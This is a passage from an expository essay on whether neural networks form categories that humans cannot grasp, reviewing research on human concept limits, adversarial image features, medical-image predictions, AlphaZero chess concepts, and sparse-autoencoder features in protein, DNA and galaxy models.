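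A formula's length also depends on the words available. With only "and", "or" and "not", the standard construction of a parity rule mentions the properties 10 times when there are three of them, 16 times when there are four and 28 times when there are five. With the word "odd", the rule for five properties fits in one short sentence. A category could therefore be impractically long to describe in the vocabulary people start with and short once they adopt a new term, so findings that people struggle with long rules partly reflect their current vocabulary.

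### How many variables at once

Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, measured a different limit, the number of variables people can process at once, by asking them to interpret graphs of interactions. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other, as when fertilizer helps tomatoes only in dry soil. If this pattern held for one variety of tomato and not for another, three variables would interact. The researchers chose interactions because people have to consider all the variables together and cannot easily split the problem into smaller ones.

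Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three variables to four. With five, people did no better than chance. Halford and colleagues concluded that a structure of four variables is at the limit of human processing capacity.

This limit is much tighter than any in the experiments on blindness, and it applies even to people who can see every bar in the graph. If a machine's category depends on 20 interacting measurements, nobody will grasp it by looking. The result therefore applies to the upper row of the table of four cases, where access is not the obstacle.

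### What notation, chunking and practice change

Five variables are much easier to handle with pencil and paper. If each variable has two settings, the graph has 32 bars. A person can pair the bars that differ only in the first variable and subtract one from the other in each pair, which leaves 16 differences. Pairing these by the second variable and subtracting again leaves 8, and doing the same for the other three variables leaves one number, which measures the five-way interaction. This takes 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 31 subtractions, each involving only two numbers.

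If the bars, each with a height of 0 or 1, show the parity of five bits, the last number is 16 or −16, as far from zero as it can be. A child who can subtract could find this number and know how strong the interaction is without being able to picture it. Vlerick and Boudry describe this situation as having a true theory with no intuitive grip on it.

*Chunking* means treating several things as one. Speed combines distance and time, and a driver can think about speed together with two or three other variables without thinking about distance and time separately. Halford, who has used speed as an example, stresses that someone thinking only of speed must unpack the chunk before considering how the time would change if the distance doubled. Chunking therefore shifts the limit on how many variables a person can consider at once but does not remove it.

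Practice can greatly extend a related limit, the number of digits a person can repeat after hearing them once. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a student whose span rose from 7 digits to 79 over more than 230 hours of practice. He was a keen runner and learned to hear groups of digits as running times. When the researchers switched to letters, his span fell back to about six, so he had learned better ways to chunk digits while his underlying capacity seems to have stayed the same. The experiment measured memory, so it is only indirect evidence about interacting variables, but it shows that a person's performance before training can fall far below what humans can achieve with practice.

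The same caution applies to the limits that Feldman and Halford measured. To show that people cannot form a concept, an experiment would have to give them every kind of help and find that they still failed. Laboratory tasks withhold most help on purpose, because the experimenter wants to know what the mind does without it. Participants work alone on arbitrary objects, usually for an hour or so. Failing such a task shows that a category is hard for an unassisted mind, which supports the weak version of the umwelt argument, but it does not show whether people could learn the category with help.

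The aids may not keep up with a machine, though. With 20 interacting variables, the method of repeated subtraction needs 1,048,575 steps. A computer can do these in a moment, but the method would also need a measurement for each of the 1,048,576 combinations of settings. A hospital's records of 10,000 patients would cover fewer than 1% of the combinations.

A network trained on the same records has the same gap in its data. If it classifies new patients correctly, it must be using a regularity that connects the combinations it has seen with those it has not. People could learn this regularity if it has a short description in a notation they can use. But it may be simple only in terms of the network's own arithmetic, much as parity is easy to describe by counting but takes a long formula if only "and", "or" and "not" are allowed.

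## People and models given the same data

A neural network sometimes sorts cases better than people do, or just differently, when both have the same photographs, game positions or measurements. A missing sense cannot explain the difference, so these comparisons test the umwelt argument's claim about categories separately from its claim about senses. Researchers can also take a category from a network and try to teach it to people.

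### Predictive patterns that people overlook

Researchers use the term *adversarial example* for a picture like the slightly altered apple that a classifier took for a toaster. Many regarded such errors as flaws in the networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of these errors come from real regularities in the pictures, which networks use and people overlook.

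Their definitions start with a *feature*, which here means any calculation that turns an image x into a number f(x), scaled so that it averages zero over all images. Let the label y be +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature is *useful* if its sign tends to match the label, so that for some ρ above zero the average over images satisfies

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

The feature is also *robust* if it stays useful after an opponent has made the most damaging small change δ to each image, so that for some γ above zero

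E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A *non-robust feature* is useful but not robust.

An invented example shows how a feature can be useful but not robust. Suppose each picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness levels from 0 to 255. Pixels in dog pictures are on average half a level brighter than some midpoint, and pixels in cat pictures are half a level darker. Individual pixels vary independently by about 20 levels, so a single pixel is almost useless for telling dogs from cats. But the average of all 10,000 varies by only 20 / √10,000 = 0.2 levels, so it falls on the correct side of the midpoint about 99% of the time. An attacker who darkens every pixel by one level moves nearly every dog picture to the cat side. People would not notice the original difference or the change, even though any photographer has the concept of average brightness.

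Ilyas and colleagues showed that real photographs contain features of this sort. Their experiment had four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on labeled pictures.
2. Give each picture a new label, and change its pixels slightly until the classifier outputs that label.
3. Train a second classifier on the altered pictures with their new labels.
4. Test the second classifier on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

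To a person, the altered collection looks like normal photographs with the wrong labels, such as a picture of a dog labeled "truck". If the small changes were meaningless noise, the second classifier could learn nothing from them that would help with ordinary pictures. One version of the experiment assigned the new labels at random. The other used a fixed substitution, so every dog might be labeled "cat", and the visible content was consistently paired with a wrong label.

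| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small pictures, ten classes) | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet (larger photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed substitution | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. In the random version, a little of the accuracy may come from visible features that the alterations happened to strengthen. That cannot explain the accuracy in the bottom row, where a classifier that learned from visible content would have scored below 10%.

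*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which come from blind spots in one particular trained network. The predictive features may also be less foreign to people than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

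### Testing people on the same pictures

Most discussions of adversarial examples assumed that people would find them meaningless. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this in eight experiments with about 200 participants each, except for one with 400. Participants learned that a machine had given each picture a surprising label, and in most experiments they had to guess the label. Some pictures were "fooling images", patterns that look like abstract art or television static but that a network classifies as a familiar object.

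| Pictures and task | Participants who beat chance | Pictures on which people beat chance |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns: the machine's label or a random one | 98% | 94% |
| Abstract patterns: the machine's first or second choice | 91% | 71% |
| Abstract patterns: all 48 labels at once | 88% | 79% |
| Patterns like television static: pick which of eight fits a given label | 81% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits with some pixels changed | 89% | 73% |
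| Photographs with a small altered patch | 87% | 100% |
| Objects with a misleading surface texture | 83% | 78% |

These percentages count the people or pictures that did better than guessing, perhaps only slightly. In the first task, participants chose the machine's label 74% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were shown the label, and nobody looking at television static would say "robin" unprompted. Zhou and Firestone compare the judgment to saying that a cloud looks like a dog, which is different from believing that it is one.

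Dujmović and colleagues, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and varied widely between people and between pictures. They attributed much of it to educated guesses from superficial features such as color. Agreement fell to near chance when they controlled the choice of pictures, the alternative labels and other design details. Both results fit the view that people can see some of what a network responds to but would not group the pictures that way themselves.

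The pictures in these experiments had fairly conspicuous alterations. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, studied changes much closer to the ones that first puzzled researchers. In one experiment, 389 people saw two copies of the same photograph, perhaps of an omelet, with no time limit. The researchers had altered one copy to make networks classify it as a cat and the other to make them classify it as a truck, and asked which copy looked more like a cat. In trials where no pixel had changed by more than 2 of its 256 levels, people agreed with the networks' choice 52% of the time. A network that was not used to make the alterations agreed 85.3% of the time.

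The advantage over guessing was only two percentage points, but it was too consistent across participants to be luck, and it grew with larger changes. Inattentive participants guessing at random would also have reduced it. People therefore register something of the signal, but it has very little influence on how they label a picture. When the researchers showed single altered pictures and asked what they were, people made few errors even with changes of 16 levels. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) had found a bias in the same direction when people saw pictures only briefly.

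### Eyesight and grouping

A person may miss a network's pattern because it is too faint or too fine to see, or may see it but group the pictures differently. Only the second case bears on concepts. Zhou and Firestone point out that some famous adversarial examples belong entirely to the first. In one, a network labels a barely altered picture of a panda as a gibbon, and the change is often too small to alter any pixel a monitor displays. The network receives the numbers directly, while people receive only what the screen and their eyes pass on, so the phrase "the same data" can be misleading even for an ordinary photograph.

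Faint differences are easy to make visible. Multiplying a difference of 2 brightness levels by 20 gives a difference of 40, which anybody can see. But when researchers isolate non-robust features and amplify them this way, people usually see what looks like colored noise. They can see the differences but often still don't know how to group them, just as people with a radio receiver that printed ten bits would still have to discover the parity rule.

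*Adversarial training* shows a network pictures with the most damaging small changes and trains it to keep the correct label, which discourages it from relying on non-robust features. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested how people respond to pictures altered using ordinary networks and adversarially trained ones. The alterations from ordinary networks hardly affected people. When the alterations came from adversarially trained networks, with a total change of 30 on the researchers' scale, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) likewise found that people recognize images built from adversarially trained networks much better than images built from standard ones.

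These results suggested that adversarial training gives networks roughly human categories. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this idea with pictures that people could easily judge. They adjusted the settings of an image-generating program until one adversarially trained classifier gave high probability to one category, such as lion, and another classifier did the same for a different category, such as golden retriever. They made 1,008 pictures using four classifiers and eight categories. Sixty people then chose between the two categories, with ten judging each picture.

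Each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 85% to 87% of the time. The classifiers did no better on pictures that all ten people agreed on.

The score near 50% is partly a result of the experiment's design. The two classifiers behind each picture gave opposite answers, and people had to choose one of the two, so whenever one classifier agreed with a person, the other did not. The average over all four therefore had to be 50%. The main finding is that no classifier scored much higher than the others, although one that shared people's category boundaries could have scored about 86%. The researchers also tested 17 classifiers that they had not used to make the pictures, which gives a fairer comparison. On average, these agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people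 agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

The obstacle here is clearly grouping, because everybody could see the pictures and used the same category names as the classifiers. But the classifiers also agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so they seem mostly to have different quirks. If they had discovered a better way than people have to separate lions from retrievers, they would probably agree on it.

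The patterns in these experiments can be sorted as follows:

| Pattern | Main obstacle for people |
|---|---|
| Changes too small for a screen to display | Eyesight |
| Faint changes of a few brightness levels across a photograph | Eyesight at first, then often grouping, because the amplified pattern looks like noise |
| Television static that a network classifies as a robin | Grouping |
| Clearly visible animals and vehicles that networks classify differently | Grouping |

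### Insight or shortcut

A category that matches no human concept may still be a bad one. A *shortcut* is a rule that predicts well only while some coincidence in the training data lasts. Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to leave their beds. A network could predict serious illness from the faint marks this machine leaves on its images. It would do well in that hospital and fail in one that uses portable machines for everybody. A doctor who had never grouped X-rays by these marks would find the category strange but learn nothing about disease from it.

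Testing a network on new pictures from the same source cannot expose a shortcut, because the coincidence is still there. One test is to change how the network learns. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, trained networks on pictures that contained only robust or only non-robust features. Some networks learned from labels, as in Ilyas's work, and others learned without them, for example by restoring pictures covered with noise. The researchers divided each method's accuracy by its accuracy with ordinary pictures, so a score of 1 means no accuracy was lost.

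On one dataset, non-robust features scored 0.645 when networks learned from labels but 0.141 when they learned by removing noise. Robust features scored 0.880 and 0.861, respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. This may go too far, because they extracted the features from networks trained with labels, which may have favored learning from labels. Ilyas and colleagues also found that networks of different designs learn similar non-robust features, so the patterns are at least not peculiar to a single network. Still, if these features captured something fundamental about what makes something a dog, they should be useful to more than one learning method.

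*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated Ilyas's experiment on five kinds of medical image. Networks that could learn only from non-robust features classified 59% of tissue slides correctly, when guessing would give 11%. The researchers then compared ordinarily trained networks, which use every feature, with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features. They tested both on the original images and on copies with blur, noise, changed contrast or heavy compression.

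| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, original | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides, degraded | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, original | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, degraded | 27.7% | 60.9% |

The non-robust features, which people cannot interpret, raised accuracy by 10 to 12 points on the original images but hurt it on the degraded ones. Shortcuts would be expected to behave this way, but the result doesn't prove that these features are shortcuts. Blur destroys fine detail, which can be genuine evidence, as it is for a pathologist examining cells under a microscope. Pneumonia was also an exception, because the non-robust features still worked well on the degraded chest X-rays. Mouton and colleagues say that tests on images from independent sources would be informative. Such tests would be better evidence, because the genuine signs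 of a disease should be the same in another hospital's images, unlike the marks of a particular machine.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The clearest comparison between a network's category and a better human one comes from physics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the paths of planets and tested whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics. Kepler had described the shapes of orbits early in the seventeenth century, and Newton later explained them with a single law, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

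The network's predictions were highly accurate. But *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up by other researchers, reports that gravitational force did not emerge in the network's internal representations, even with 20 billion tokens (small units of data) of training data.

A simple case shows how prediction and explanation can come apart. Take a planet on a circular orbit, and record its position relative to its star ten times per orbit, so that it moves 36 degrees between records. Each new position then follows from the last two:

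next position = 1.618 × current position − previous position

The number 1.618 is twice the cosine of 36 degrees. Anyone could use this rule to predict the planet's path forever without having heard of force or mass. By Newton's law, if the star had four times the mass and the planet still followed a circle of the same size, the planet would go around in half the time, so it would move 72 degrees between records and the multiplier would be 0.618. The old rule can't be used to predict this change because it summarizes only one orbit, while Newton's law also covers orbits that nobody has observed.

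Vafa and colleagues looked for this kind of difference with an *inductive bias probe*. They give a trained network a small amount of information about a new task and examine how it extrapolates. If the network has learned Newtonian mechanics, its extrapolations should be consistent with Newtonian forces. They report that networks that do better on such probes also do better after further training on tasks that depend on the same laws.

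A similar study of the board game Othello identified the category a network was using instead. The network's extrapolations followed the set of legal next moves. Two boards with different arrangements of pieces can allow the same moves, so a network that groups boards this way misses differences that matter later in the game. No Othello player would think about the board like this, and players have good reason not to, but the category can be explained in one sentence.

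These networks received all the relevant information about the orbits or the game, so their failures have nothing to do with senses. The failures also show why not finding familiar concepts inside a network is ambiguous. The probe suggests that the orbit network had learned less than Newton, but someone who didn't find Newton's force in it might conclude that it understood gravity in some superior way.

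### Sex and race in medical images

In medicine, networks have found things that experts had missed. Poplin and colleagues, in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The networks could tell a patient's sex with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97. Here, the AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random photograph from one sex than to a random photograph from the other, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect performance gives 1. Eye doctors had not known that the photographs contained this information.

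Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had yet replicated the result. Other studies reported lower figures. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (2021), reported an AUC of 0.80 for photographs from a mixed population of patients. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a network with an AUC of 0.93 on photographs from the collection that supplied its training data. On 252 photographs from a specialist eye clinic, it was right 78.6% of the time. Its accuracy there was 69.4% for patients with disease of the fovea, the small area responsible for sharp central vision, and 85.4% for healthy eyes. The signal is real, and some of it probably comes from the fovea, but its strength depends on the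 patients.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, then asked whether people could learn to see a patient's sex in a retinal photograph. They trained a network to classify patients by sex and studied visualizations of which parts of each photograph influenced its answers. From these they wrote hypotheses in ordinary medical terms and tested them on further photographs. The differences that held up included the length and branching of blood vessels and the darkness of the area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

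Finally, they taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the doctors did no better than chance or than 31 people with no expertise. Afterwards they improved with an effect size of 2.63 standard deviations, where psychologists usually call 0.8 large. An effect size measures the gain relative to the spread of scores, not how many photographs the doctors got right. If their scores had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, for example, the gain would be about 13 points.

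This is the weak version of the umwelt argument, with no new sense involved. Doctors had looked at these photographs for years without forming the category, and then learned it from a short course. It is less clear that they learned the *network's* category, because the researchers used the visualizations as inspiration and then found measurable differences of their own. The network may combine other features as well. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025), a later study of diabetic eye disease, matched men and women for age, ethnicity and severity of disease so that a network could not use, say, an age difference between the groups as a shortcut.

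Networks can also help people learn categories that experts already use. *L-WISE* (2024) describes a method that selects training pictures by how difficult they are for a network and exaggerates the features that mark each category. The method improved novices' accuracy on unaided tests and shortened their training by 20% to 23%. The tasks included classifying tissue samples and skin lesions, which beginners find very hard.

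The case of race is more troubling and less settled. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) reported in *Reading Race* that networks could identify patients' race from medical images, including X-rays, which doctors cannot do. The journal version, with Judy Gichoya as first author, followed in 2022. Obvious explanations such as body weight did not account for the result, and the networks still succeeded after the researchers badly degraded the images. Self-reported race is a social category, so there is no reason to expect a single anatomical sign of it.

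William Lotter found in 2024 that the settings used to take and process chest X-rays influence these predictions. That suggests part of the signal comes from how hospitals X-ray different groups of patients rather than from the patients' bodies. If so, people could learn that part of the category from a list of machine settings, and they would be learning about the hospitals. The rest of the signal is unexplained, and it would be a mistake to assume it must be either a biological discovery or another artifact.

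### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

In chess, people and machines both know the whole position, so they clearly have access to the same information. When the machine beats every human player, it is also hard to argue that it relies on shortcuts. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in the journal PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract chess concepts from AlphaZero that people did not have and to teach them to four leading grandmasters.

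The researchers represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity and collected *prototypes*, positions in which the concept matters strongly. They discarded most candidate concepts, keeping only those that contained something missing from human games and that another network could learn from the prototypes. They judged learning by whether that network chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. Each grandmaster tried to solve some of the prototypes for the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves for them, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

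All four players improved. This is encouraging but modest evidence, because the researchers taught every participant and had no comparison group of equally strong players who only practiced. Some of the gain could have come from getting used to the unusual puzzles. Players also only had to find the right move, which they might do without being able to explain the idea behind it. But memorization is an unlikely explanation because the positions were new, and any improvement is notable in players who have studied chess since childhood.

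Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge beyond what people have, but that it is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". This describes the concepts the grandmasters studied fairly well. But the researchers discarded any candidate that no other network could learn from examples, so the selection favored concepts that could be taught. Some of the discarded candidates were probably just directions in the network's activity with no coherent use, though others may have been real concepts too intricate to convey through a handful of positions. If AlphaZero has a concept that people cannot form, it would most likely be among the discarded candidates.

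## Models trained on data no human sense receives

The umwelt argument is about machines whose data come from things people cannot perceive, unlike chessboards or X-rays, which anyone can look at. Some of the best-studied examples come from biology. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, of which there are 20 common types. DNA is a chain of four types of chemical unit, written A, C, G and T. Humans cannot sense the order of the units in either chain, but researchers have trained large networks on enormous numbers of these chains.

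The laboratory machines that read the chains are transducers that turn the order of the units into a string of letters. In principle, a person can read this string as easily as a network can, but people don't have everyday categories for such strings the way they do for pictures of dogs. If new inputs lead to concepts that humans cannot grasp, these networks are a good place to look for them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

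Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, studied a small version of ESM-2, a network trained to predict hidden amino acids in a protein from the others in the chain. Each of its six layers, or stages of processing, represents every amino acid as a list of 320 numbers. Reading these numbers one at a time reveals little, because a network can use the same number for several unrelated patterns, a phenomenon called *superposition*.

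A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the patterns. It is a small network that works in two steps. It first turns the 320 numbers into 10,240 *activations*, one for each feature, nearly all of them zero. Then it uses the activations to rebuild the original list:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₁₀₂₄₀d₁₀₂₄₀

Here x is the list of 320 numbers, b is a constant list, f₁ is the activation of the first feature, and d₁ is that feature's *direction*, a list of 320 numbers that stays the same for every protein. Training minimizes the difference between the rebuilt list and the original, plus a penalty that grows with the total of the activations.

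The penalty separates the patterns. Suppose a layer had only two numbers and the autoencoder had three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The autoencoder could rebuild the list (2, 2) by giving each of the first two directions an activation of 2, for a total of 4, or by giving the third direction alone an activation of about 2.8. The penalty is lower for the single direction, so the autoencoder finds one pattern where a person reading the two numbers separately might have assumed two.

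The main difference between a sparse autoencoder and a probe is that nobody has to name the autoencoder's features in advance. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that methods that test for known concepts cannot discover patterns that nobody has specified. The drawback of sparse autoencoders is that training produces thousands of unnamed features, and someone has to work out what each one responds to.

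### Labeling the features of a protein model

Simon and Zou compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a protein database whose entries experts have reviewed. Its annotations mark, for example, where a protein binds a metal or which stretch of the chain forms a particular structure. They used 433 such concepts and scored every feature against every concept with two quantities:

- *Precision* is the share of the amino acids a feature marks that lie inside a region annotated with the concept.
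- *Recall* is the share of the annotated regions in which the feature marks at least one amino acid.

The score, called F1, combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The unusual definition of recall, which counts regions instead of amino acids, makes a large difference to the scores. One feature marks just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a type of region hundreds of amino acids long. It found all 45 of these regions in the test proteins and marked nothing else, so its precision was 1. Its recall and F1 score were also 1, but if recall had counted amino acids, it would have been 0.011 and the F1 score about 0.02.

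Simon and Zou counted a match when a feature scored above 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. In the best layer, 2,548 of the 10,240 features matched a Swiss-Prot concept. At most 46 of the layer's original numbers matched when scored individually. The features covered up to 143 of the 433 concepts, compared with 15 for the individual numbers. When Simon and Zou shuffled the network's settings and trained new autoencoders on the result, no feature matched a concept, although hundreds responded to particular types of amino acid. The biological features therefore depend on what the network learned. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of such models, gives a different count for ESM-2, 2,309 features.

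A match can be loose. A feature with a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1 scores 0.57 and counts as a match, although 60% of the amino acids it marks lie outside the concept. Simon and Zou describe three features that were labeled "TonB-dependent receptor beta barrel", a barrel-shaped structure in certain bacterial proteins. One scored 0.998 and picks out these barrels. The other two scored 0.793 and 0.611 and respond to beta barrels in general. Other features are narrower than their labels, like the one that marks two positions in a long region. The 2,548 matches therefore include many categories that are close to a known concept but not the same as it.

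### What became of the unlabeled features

Even in the best layer, about 7,700 features matched no Swiss-Prot annotation, and across all layers fewer than 20% of features matched one. The unmatched features are the obvious place to look for alien abstractions.

Simon and Zou asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, to describe a random sample of 1,200 features, labeled or not. For each feature, Claude saw proteins that activated it to different degrees, along with their Swiss-Prot entries. It then used its description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72. Features that matched Swiss-Prot concepts well were hardly easier to describe than the rest, since the correlation between how well a feature matched and how well its description predicted activation was only 0.11.

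One unlabeled feature responded to the hexapeptide beta helix, a coil-like structure that Swiss-Prot does not annotate. The description of this feature was less accurate than those of some others, possibly because the structure occurs in proteins with very different functions. Biologists already had a name for the structure, but the feature looked unfamiliar because the list of labels was incomplete.

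In other cases the database lacked annotations for particular proteins. A feature that responds to a short pattern called a Nudix box was highly active on one protein that wasn't annotated as having it, and an entry in another database, InterPro, confirmed that the protein contains the pattern. Simon and Zou also found a feature that suggests where some bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound, at sites nobody had annotated, though they say this would need further work to validate.

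Other researchers have found similar candidates. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* studies a model trained to predict how much heat nanobodies, a type of small antibody, can withstand. Some of the model's features pick out chemical bonds already known to stabilize these molecules, while others pick out amino acids whose role nobody had described. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also uses features from protein models to suggest mechanisms that biologists could test.

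A prediction that a particular amino acid makes a protein more stable would be new knowledge, but it would use only familiar concepts. The features that people have explained are also a biased sample, because they explain the easiest ones first. Most of the others have no label, and some may be artifacts of the autoencoder rather than categories the network uses.

### Viral DNA in a genome model

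*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* describes Evo 2, a model from the nonprofit Arc Institute trained on 9 trillion units of DNA from all domains of life. In *Interpreting Evo 2*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes training sparse autoencoders on the model. The main one has 32,768 features. It keeps only the strongest activations, an average of 64 for each DNA unit, and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalizing large total activation.

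Some features respond to stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and others to the boundaries between coding and noncoding stretches. Still others respond to helices and sheets, the common shapes into which parts of a protein fold, although the model received only strings of DNA letters. Goodfire gives examples of features that match known concepts but doesn't report how many do, so there is no figure comparable to Simon and Zou's 2,548.

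The most thoroughly tested feature responds to *prophages*, viral DNA that has inserted itself into a bacterium's genome. It also responds to spacers, the short pieces of viral DNA that many bacteria store between repeated sequences as a record of past infections. When the Evo 2 team replaced the spacers with scrambled letters, the feature remained active, even though the letters no longer came from a virus. The model had apparently learned to associate this part of the genome with viruses instead of memorizing viral sequences, so "viral DNA" is a useful but inexact label for the feature.

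*LAMBDA*, an independent benchmark for finding prophages, tested the same feature on other genomes. In some, the feature was cleanly active in the prophage regions, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A classifier trained on Evo 2's internal activity to find prophages scored 0.680. The researchers' label therefore describes the feature's activity well in some genomes and badly in others, and nobody has said what the feature tracks in the others.

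### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

In the clearest case so far, an unexpected category turned out to be very simple. Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente trained its model Pleiades on DNA sequences and on *methylation*, chemical tags on DNA that affect how genes work. Its researchers then used Pleiades to build a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample. They trained the classifier on 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

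In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Goodfire investigated the classifier with a sparse autoencoder. Nine features accounted for most of its performance, and all nine closely followed the length of the DNA fragment. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked methylation, but not fragment length, to Alzheimer's.

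Fragment length is known to reflect how DNA winds around protein spools in a cell. A fragment from one spool is typically about 147 base pairs long, or 167 with the stretch that leads to the next spool. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths to look for tumors, so Goodfire's finding was a new use for an existing concept.

To check the result, the researchers built a much simpler classifier. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 most consistently useful. They then tested the classifier on 25 other people, using the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

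| Information used | AUC on the other 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The intervals overlap too much for a sample of 25 people to show that fragment length is better. Goodfire also warns that the length might reflect how laboratories collected the samples instead of the disease, much as a network might learn the marks of a portable X-ray machine. If the result holds up, doctors will have learned something about Alzheimer's from a model with 7 billion parameters. Fragment length is easy to understand, and a classifier that uses it would fit on one page.

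### Galaxies and the limits of the labels

Wu and Walmsley (2025), in *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology*, used sparse autoencoders to find features in networks trained with images from Euclid, a European space telescope that records visible and near-infrared light. They compared these features with known concepts from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers answer a branching series of questions about a galaxy's shape. An older method, which looks for the directions in which a network's activity varies most, mainly found features that matched the questions. The autoencoders' features matched the Galaxy Zoo labels better and included interpretable ones that the questions do not cover.

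Wu and Walmsley see this as a way to discover phenomena beyond human-defined classification. But people may have no trouble understanding a feature that a questionnaire leaves out, and calling the feature interpretable implies that somebody could recognize what it shows. Galaxy images are also a weaker test of the umwelt argument than DNA, because people can look at them.

Each of these studies labeled features by starting from known concepts, which favors those concepts in several ways. Simon and Zou trained 20 autoencoders for each layer and kept the one whose features best matched the database, so one that was better at isolating unfamiliar patterns could have been discarded. Much of the search through Evo 2 also began with a known concept, such as a helix, and looked for the features that were most active where it occurs. Arc Institute's public display of the results, the *Evo Mechanistic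 Interpretability Visualizer*, shows features that correspond to known genomic concepts and ranks them by how accurately they do so. Someone browsing it could easily conclude that the model uses the same concepts as a biologist.

The labels are also incomplete, so the unmatched features look stranger than they are. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main database of short functional patterns in the proteins of complex organisms had only about 350 entries in 2025, because identifying each one takes a lot of laboratory work. An unlabeled feature could correspond to something a specialist would recognize at once, something nobody has thought of, or nothing useful.

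| Model | Features that matched known concepts | Features that did not | What people learned about the unmatched features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 (proteins) | Up to 2,548 of 10,240 in a layer | About 7,700 in that layer | One responds to a known structure that the database does not annotate; most have no label |
| Evo 2 (DNA) | Examples such as prophages and protein helices | No count | The search from known concepts does not reach them |
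| Pleiades (DNA in blood) | All nine features behind most of the Alzheimer's predictions | None of the nine | Not applicable |
| Euclid networks (galaxies) | Features that match Galaxy Zoo questions | Features outside the questions | Some are interpretable |

An unlabeled feature may also come from the tool used to extract it rather than from the model. *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) points out that a sparse autoencoder has only two layers, which limits how accurately it can break down a network's activity. The paper describes a galaxy network that uses sparse features from the start, so they don't have to be extracted afterwards.

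### Do different learners converge?

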